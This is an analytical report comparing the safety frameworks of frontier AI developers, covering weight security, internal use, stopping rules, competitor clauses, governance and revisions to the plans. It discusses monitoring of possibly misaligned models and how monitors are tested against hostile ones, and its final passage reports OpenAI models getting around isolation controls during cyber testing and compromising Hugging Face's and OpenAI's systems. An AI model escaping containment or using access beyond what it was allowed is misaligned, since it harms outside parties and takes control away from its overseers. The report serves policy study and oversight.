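Meta's February 2025 framework barred the release of a model at its High level until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. METR reports that Meta defined both levels by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario. Testers could therefore check whether the risk is moderate by examining the model with its safeguards in place, although this would resemble the method that OpenAI abandoned as flawed.

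### Protecting the weights

Filters and monitoring work only while a model runs on computers the company controls, so a company that fails to protect its weights may lose most of its other safeguards.

RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on the attackers each level should withstand. Google DeepMind used this scale in its 2025 framework.

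| RAND level | Attackers it should withstand | Models for which Google DeepMind recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Those that help with weapons, cyberattack or manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Those that substantially speed up AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Those that could fully automate AI research |
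| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Under these recommendations, a model that helps people make biological weapons needs protection against opportunistic professionals, but not necessarily against a crime syndicate. Google DeepMind presented the security levels as a minimum for the whole industry, because one company's security does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another. That is reasonable, but a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a company's promise to reach a level by a certain date.

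Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and government programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not government programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. RAND's third level is the closest match, but it includes insiders.

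The controls Anthropic planned in 2024 were more concrete than the standard. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The security team would search the offices for surveillance devices and plant fake weights to expose intruders.

OpenAI lists security practices that it requires for models at the High level, rather than committing to a RAND level. Its framework describes attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI must limit access to those who need it for their work, keep security staff on call around the clock, and have outside auditors check its controls regularly. The Frontier Governance Framework adds that OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, and requires several people to approve access. An auditor could check these practices more easily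 than judge whether Anthropic would withstand a particular kind of attacker, but the list gives the public little idea of which attackers the controls would stop.

OpenAI's framework also has no security standard for the most dangerous models, those at the Critical level. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattack, it announced stronger encryption, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company was also encrypting checkpoints, the copies saved during training, by the time it released the model in September. These measures are specific, but OpenAI chose them after it knew the model might be at the Critical level, and the framework still has no standard for it.

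Meta's 2025 framework called for protection against hacking and theft. For models at its Critical level, which Meta considered the most dangerous, it called for this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so cost could limit their security.

### Use inside the company

Meta had the clearest rule about who may use a dangerous model before release. At the High level only a core research team could have access, and at the Critical level only a small number of experts. An auditor could check the rule against the company's access records, though "core" and "small" leave some room for dispute.

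OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. But it requires safeguards against biological misuse only before external release. Its safeguards against misalignment apply to "large-scale" internal deployment, a term it doesn't define. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

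The gap matters most for AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer can use such a model heavily without releasing it. In 2025, Google DeepMind required a safety case for large-scale internal use of models that reached its thresholds for automated research. OpenAI has no such requirement for models at its High level for self-improvement. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, but this requirement doesn't restrict who may use the model in the meantime.

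OpenAI has added stricter rules outside its framework. Since Astra, a model must pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Under the measures that OpenAI published on 18 November, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Because that limit is specific, an auditor could test it, unlike a promise of "appropriate" controls.

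### Models that may pursue wrong aims

The frameworks also have to deal with models that cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's lists five arguments that the company can use to show that a misaligned model would not do so:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
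- People and other AI systems would detect and prevent harmful actions.
- The model lacks the access or permissions it would need.

As with misuse, one or more of these arguments must cover each plausible route to harm. Testers can check the argument from oversight, for instance, by training a hostile model, or playing the part of one, and measuring how often the monitors catch it.

Some of these arguments get weaker as models improve. The first would be hard to make for Astra, given its cyberattack abilities. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Astra was better at respecting security restrictions. The company therefore has to rely more on evidence that the model is well aligned, or on restricting what the model can access.

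OpenAI's framework is less clear about when the company must make such an argument. A model at the High level for cyberattack needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI should also produce a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model is at the High or Critical level for any tracked danger and has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. But the framework lists this report only as a "potential response" and gives no threshold for long-range autonomy, so readers cannot tell when the report is due.

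Anthropic used to require an "affirmative case" only for a model that crossed a capability threshold for automated AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than that one, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Under the current policy, the regular risk reports cover sabotage by misaligned models. This is an improvement, because the company must make its argument even when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

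Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had thresholds for misalignment, while Meta's had none.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes making the argument even earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules, so for now the proposal remains an intention.

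### How much protection, and at what cost

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify numerically how far safeguards must reduce risk, and neither did Google DeepMind's or Meta's in 2025. When Anthropic introduced its risk reports, it said they would "quantify risk", but its August report still described the risk from misalignment in words. Drug makers, by contrast, must plan how to measure whether their extra safeguards work.

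xAI came closest to a numerical standard. Its 2025 limit on answers to restricted queries was in effect a target for refusals. OpenAI published a comparable figure for Astra only after building the safeguards. On its tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it failed to refuse thus fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction.

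That is a large improvement, but the framework had set no refusal rate for Astra to meet. An 8.5% failure rate would exceed xAI's 5% limit, although the tests differ and OpenAI's could well be harder. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring behind the refusals, so we cannot judge from this figure alone how likely an attacker is to succeed.

Commitments of resources are even rarer in the plans. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for "resourcing" its implementation, but doesn't commit any amount of money, staff or computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, but it published that estimate only in August 2026, when the system was already running. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, since the 20% isn't a share of all OpenAI's computing power. If monitored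 work accounted for a quarter of that total, monitoring would add only 5% to it.

The figure also varies substantially between workloads. In September OpenAI extended monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools. It said this came at "significant compute cost" but did not give an estimate this time.

OpenAI requires monitoring for certain kinds of work but doesn't promise how thorough it will be. If computing power ran short, the company could halve its spending on each monitored task and still comply with everything it has published about cost. A fixed budget would not necessarily be better, since cheaper monitors might eventually do the same job.

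## When the plans say work must stop, and who decides

A model can become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. To guard against this, a company can adopt a stopping rule, a promise to stop work under stated conditions. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the London research nonprofit GovAI.

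A useful stopping rule needs a trigger, an action, a decision-maker and a condition for resuming work. A company can keep putting off the decision if the trigger is unclear, and it can end a pause as soon as the pause becomes expensive if the rule has no condition for resuming. If the action is to hold back a release, the company loses sales, but its staff can still use the model and train the next one. Halting training sets the company back further, because it also loses time against its competitors.

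### What each company has promised to stop

The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta follow their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High level for a tracked danger | Release | Chief executive or a designee | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI | High level for cyberattack | Large-scale internal use | Chief executive or a designee | Safeguards against misalignment |
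| OpenAI | Critical level for a tracked danger | Further development | Chief executive or a designee | OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
| Anthropic | Threshold for automated research, with a clear lead over competitors | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong argument that the risk is contained, or loss of the lead |
| Anthropic | Threshold for automated research, when all competitors at or near it have strong safeguards | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic reduces risk at least as much as they do |
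| Google DeepMind | Any capability threshold | Release | Company councils | Safety case |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for automated research | Large-scale internal use | Company councils | Safety case |
| Meta | High level | Release | A leadership team | Risk reduced to moderate |

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level appears to be the strictest because it stops development itself, but the condition for resuming is weak. OpenAI has to halt only until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls for that level, which a team could do in a few days. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI judges for itself whether they are sufficient.

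Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't explicitly require development to stop if the risk is too high. However, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold, and those conditions could serve as triggers for stopping later.

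Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research, not to those that cross its thresholds for weapons. The company said in November that it had met the research threshold, so the promises could now matter. The first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Neither applies if even one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards or says little about them. That is the most likely situation in a close race, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of these situations.

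In all other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing. Since April 2026 its policy has also stated that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it already had that freedom, and the statement doesn't commit it to anything.

xAI's 2025 framework had a numerical trigger, its limit on answers to restricted queries. But xAI also wrote, as the Future of Life Institute noted in a comparison of that year's frameworks, that the expected benefits of a release could outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, so a model over the limit might still come out.

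### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work, at first because of an accident rather than because a threshold had been reached. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

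On 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattack, it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. The framework's instruction to "halt further development" sounds broader. OpenAI may have reasoned that it hadn't yet confirmed the level, or that the new controls were the missing specification, but it didn't explain. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the level on 1 September.

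Before restarting, OpenAI wanted to train and test models on a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It didn't publish how much evidence would be enough or who approved the restart. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This was less drastic than withholding the whole model, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work.

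OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes stop valuable work for safety. It is weaker evidence that the framework works, because OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume largely by rules it wrote during the pause.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic is one of several companies whose promises depend on what other companies do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI brief, examined thirteen frameworks, METR's twelve and one from Shanghai AI Lab. It found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly measured their models' risk against that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

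The six texts differ a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind allowed itself to lower the security of a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta and Microsoft made the comparison at an earlier step, when judging how dangerous a model was. Meta rated a model Critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon is the least clear case because it wrote of help beyond "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

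Anthropic has since replaced its clause with one that requires a special procedure if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

### What the plans would permit

Suppose a company finds that its new model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its safeguards aren't ready. Suppose also that a competitor has already released a similar model with no safeguards.

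OpenAI could announce that it was lowering its requirements if it met the other conditions of its competitor clause. Almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition that it stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI might not need the clause, because under its framework the people who judge whether safeguards are sufficient must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The competitor's release could therefore count in favour of OpenAI's model in an ordinary decision, without the special announcement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model at the Critical level if a competitor had released a similar one.

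Anthropic plans to protect such a model at least as well as it does now, whatever its competitors do. If those protections weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to release the model, since the policy wouldn't automatically block it. If their case for release relied heavily on the competitor's model, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, would have to approve the risk report. If they also judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, Anthropic would have to explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify going ahead, and what it has done to press for regulation.

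If the model instead crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the competitor would have no strong safeguards for Anthropic to match.

After the competitor's release, Google DeepMind's 2025 text would have let it relax the security of its weights, on the grounds that a thief would gain little by stealing them, but DeepMind would still have needed a safety case before releasing its own model. A Meta model could have dropped from Critical to High without changing, because the catastrophe would now be possible without it. Meta would then have had to reduce the risk to moderate before releasing the model. xAI's limit would not have changed, because it depends only on how xAI's own model answers.

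### Whether it helps to stop alone

One argument for these clauses is that extra caution achieves little once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Another is that a developer who pauses alone lets less careful developers take the lead. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues noted that no framework openly stated this worry about competitive disadvantage. Anthropic now states it in its current policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

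Other companies make similar arguments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues a lab holding back by itself can lose ground, and that the company said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

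The argument about losing the lead is stronger against pausing training than against withholding a release. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it for safety research, though it loses revenue that would pay for more of that research. OpenAI released its most capable model within days of restarting its largest training run, which suggests that a company can pause briefly without falling far behind, but this is weak evidence about a six-month pause.

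One objection is that if every company reasons this way, no one stops. Suppose three companies are each willing to stop if the other two do. Each sees the others continuing, so it continues too, and all three take a risk that none of them wanted.

Williams and colleagues add that standards can slip gradually. Each company may judge its own small increase in risk acceptable, but the increases compound. If six companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, it ends up 34% higher.

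They also suspect that extra caution achieves more than the companies think. Attackers may not know that the competitor's model can help them, may find it hard to use, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Attackers' ignorance of the competitor's model can matter a lot. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 2% chance of success if a model helps. Only 12 know about the competitor's unprotected model. The other 8 try the better-known company's model, whose safeguards stop 95% of them. The expected number of successful attacks is then about 0.25 a year, or one every four years. If the better-known company drops its safeguards because the competitor has none, all 20 get help, and the expected number rises to 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. Dropping the safeguards would make no difference only if all 20 already knew about the competitor's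 model.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second one with the same fault exposes more people to it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

A company would also have to know what its competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. Even with full access to its own model, Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold when it released the model under stronger safeguards. Some of a competitor's safeguards may be invisible from outside, so a company could easily conclude that they are weaker than its own. The GovAI brief points out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

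The companies have replied to this objection. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But it would be comparing itself with whichever company had released the dangerous model, so the least careful developer could still set the standard. Anthropic says it will match competitors that have strong safeguards, admit when the absolute risk is high, and argue for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety case. OpenAI has since proposed that labs agree on shared limits. Both companies are looking to common rules to do what their own stopping rules can't, which concedes much of the objection.

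### Who can order a stop

At OpenAI, the decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

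The group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. This person can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms, so an adviser who often recommends delay depends for reappointment on the people whose plans the advice would delay. The committees that monitor drug trials are more independent.

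OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee may review them and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee before releasing a model. The board could withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, but it couldn't undo harm already done or recall published weights. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risks, though the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention any power for them to block a release.

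Anthropic's procedure depends on its risk reports. Its experts write a draft, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The officer, a member of staff, also approves relevant decisions about models, interprets the policy and checks major contracts against it. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree.

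The board and the Trust normally receive the report after these two have approved it. According to the Future of Life Institute, decisions in 2025 still went to both bodies before the company proceeded. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust could use these powers to expose a bad decision, but they don't allow it to block the decision.

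The exception is a decision in which the comparison with competitors plays a major role. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. This is a real check, which OpenAI's competitor clause lacks. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. The timing is also unclear, because risk reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model.

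When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company needs a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve. Version 2.0 of its framework gave three examples of these bodies: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both within Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list joins the three with "and/or", so it is unclear which council has to agree, or whether one could stop a release that another had approved. The Future of Life Institute still relied on this older version when it described the company's decision-making in 2025.

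Reviewers could tell even less about who decides at Meta and xAI. At Meta, research and product teams review the remaining risk, and then a leadership team approves the release, halts it or asks for more testing. The Future of Life Institute could not establish who is on that leadership team. It found no oversight body in xAI's framework. xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular risks and said it might temporarily shut down a system if necessary, but the Institute found no account of who would decide whether to deploy one.

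## How the plans have been rewritten, and whether they were followed

A company that finds its own rule too burdensome can obey it, break it or rewrite it, and rewriting has been common. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Anthropic's nine versions

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to a British government initiative, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

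According to GovAI, Anthropic's promise originally allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The table lists the main changes, with the reasons Anthropic gave. ASL-3 is the third of its safety levels.

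| Version | Before | After | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that succeeds at half of a set of autonomy tasks needs ASL-3 safeguards | The same ability leads only to more testing | Looser | Such abilities do not warrant ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold for AI research | New threshold | Stricter | AI could advance faster than anyone can assess it |
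| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | Looser | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Looser | A company that pauses alone may make the world less safe |
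| 3.0, February 2026 | Reports on particular models | Regular reports on overall risk | Stricter | More transparency and accountability |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic picks outside reviewers | The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and can demand a review | Stricter | None stated |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |
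| 3.4, July 2026 | No duty to disclose redactions | Anthropic must disclose them in general terms | Stricter | None stated |

The rules that Anthropic has loosened are mostly about what it must do before going ahead with a model, while those it has tightened are mostly about what it tells other people. Readers of version 3.4 will learn more about the company's risks than readers of version 1.0 could, but the company makes fewer promises about what it will do if those risks are high.

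Anthropic also changed several promises shortly before they would have taken effect. On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3, it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level, though the same update added a higher threshold for weapons, so Anthropic was still planning ahead. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it applied ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in October 2024, when Anthropic clarified which attackers the standard covered.

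The third case concerns automated research. Until February 2026, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was getting hard to rule this out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to write a case that the risks were acceptable, and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for its stronger models, so the public lost less than this suggests.

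Staff examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so timing like this doesn't prove a bad motive. But it does mean a promise about a distant capability is less reliable than one about a model already in use.

Version 3.0 contained the biggest change. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if competitors did less. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic raises if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. For example, defending model weights against states became a recommendation to the industry. GovAI also noted that the new version dropped references to nuclear, radiological and cyber risks without explanation.

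GovAI's reviewers at first disliked the rewrite, but came to view it more positively after studying it closely, particularly because they thought the roadmap and the risk reports made Anthropic more transparent. They were less worried than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They also said Anthropic could have compensated with new promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

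Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI's limits on risk after safeguards

In December 2023, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework as a "beta". Under it, OpenAI was to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

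The April 2025 version has no such rating. It instead requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI made the change because it had come to see repeated capability tests as a poor way to judge safeguards. OpenAI may well be right about the tests, but the new requirement relies on judgment and has no fixed pass mark.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack on 1 September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards brought its rating down two levels, from critical to medium. They might have done so, but nobody outside the company can tell, because OpenAI no longer rates models with their safeguards in place.

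Other parts of the 2025 version were stricter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though critical of the new version overall, found it much better on misaligned models used inside the company, a subject the old version had covered in one sentence. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, and said it would deal with it through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A year later, harmful manipulation returned as a risk category in OpenAI's other framework, which it wrote for regulators.

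The next rewrite was still unfinished in November 2026. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Constantin reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI has meanwhile published its new rules on monitoring and isolation in blog posts. Many of these rules are stricter than the framework, but the company could withdraw them without formally amending anything.

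### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered cases where a model approached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The company would then pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so the framework never required it to pause.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, added recommended security levels for each threshold, a more consistent procedure for approving releases, and a section on models that might deceive their developers. Version 3.0, published that September, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended the requirement for a safety case to large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind attributed these revisions to experience with the earlier versions and discussions with outside experts.

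Most of these changes made the framework stricter or broader, but the 2025 text narrowed the provisions on stopping. It required a safety case before release and some internal use, which is a firmer condition than "additional protocols", but didn't apply this requirement to training.

### The finding of July 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

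The finding is accurate for Anthropic, which gave up a general promise to pause. It is partly accurate for OpenAI, which still has a rule for halting development at the Critical level but no longer has a fixed limit on the risk that remains afterwards. Google DeepMind had less to give up because its original promise allowed an alternative. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development of any model at its Critical level, so weakening that rule would be a real loss.

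### The case for correcting early promises

The companies argue that they made their first promises without knowing how the models would develop. Anthropic notes that when it wrote its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and that by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI likewise points out that it wrote its framework well before any model came near the levels the framework described.

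Anthropic's experience with biology is the best evidence for this argument. The company had expected it to be clear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models began passing most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

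Some required safeguards also turned out to be out of reach. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says this would have defeated the purpose.

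GovAI also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause, staff have a reason not to declare it, and the public may be misled about the risk. A company that doesn't have to pause can more easily be honest. GovAI concludes that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception.

Ignorance explains the changes to tests and thresholds well, but it is a weaker explanation for dropping the promise to pause. In 2023 Anthropic already expected its rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" and wrote that complying might take research breakthroughs. By its own account, it also knew that it probably couldn't carry out some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, but they mostly didn't. Anthropic learned that the promise would be harder to keep than it had hoped, which was the situation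 in which the promise mattered most.

Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content to comply with ASL-3, and that other companies adopted similar frameworks and filters. But GovAI fears that companies that copied Anthropic's promises will now copy its retreat from them without adding the risk reports.

### What a sound amendment procedure contains

A company has to be able to correct its plan, but the people relying on the plan need some protection against convenient corrections. Four things help:

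- The company gives notice before a change takes effect, so that critics can respond.
- It gives a reason for each change.
- Someone outside the company reviews the change.
- Old versions stay available, so that anyone can compare them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company keeps every version online, with a log of changes that usually includes reasons. From version 3.1 onwards, it also provides a marked-up comparison with the previous version. Its August risk report has a chapter on changes to the policy since the previous report.

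Anthropic's procedure is weaker on notice and outside review. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and the Trust only advises on amendments. Within six weeks of version 3.0's release, readers had pointed out that the threshold for automated research could mean two quite different things, and Anthropic had to issue a correction. If Anthropic had published a draft for comment a month earlier, readers might have caught this before the text took effect.

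OpenAI gave reasons for its 2025 rewrite and has given months of notice of another. It says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but it hasn't published a draft for them to comment on. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a chapter on approving updates. Google DeepMind has explained its major revisions in public posts. None of the three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has committed to independent approval of changes that loosen its rules.

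### How well companies kept their word

In October 2024 Anthropic published an unusually frank review of its own compliance, reporting four lapses in the first year of its policy. It had completed a round of tests late, omitted some elicitation techniques, left out the safety buffer, and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the text. It considered the risk minimal in every case. It dealt with three of the lapses at least partly by changing the policy, for instance by doubling the interval between tests. It dealt with the missing techniques entirely by changing what staff did.

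About once a year, Anthropic now commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess whether the results were safe. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports.

By its own assessment, Anthropic has also met one of the public goals it set itself. The goal was to build an internal method for defeating its own filters on weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

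The best study comparing companies covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards, on matters such as security testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half.

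Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A company could get zero because it did nothing or because it kept its work secret, and secrecy is more defensible in security than elsewhere. In either case, the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to judge, because signatories had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Eight signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, missed the deadline and still had no full framework in December 2025. xAI produced only a draft in time. It promised a finished version within three months but took about six.

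### OpenAI's framework under strain in 2026

The accident at Hugging Face was a harder test of a framework than any deadline. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems as well as parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

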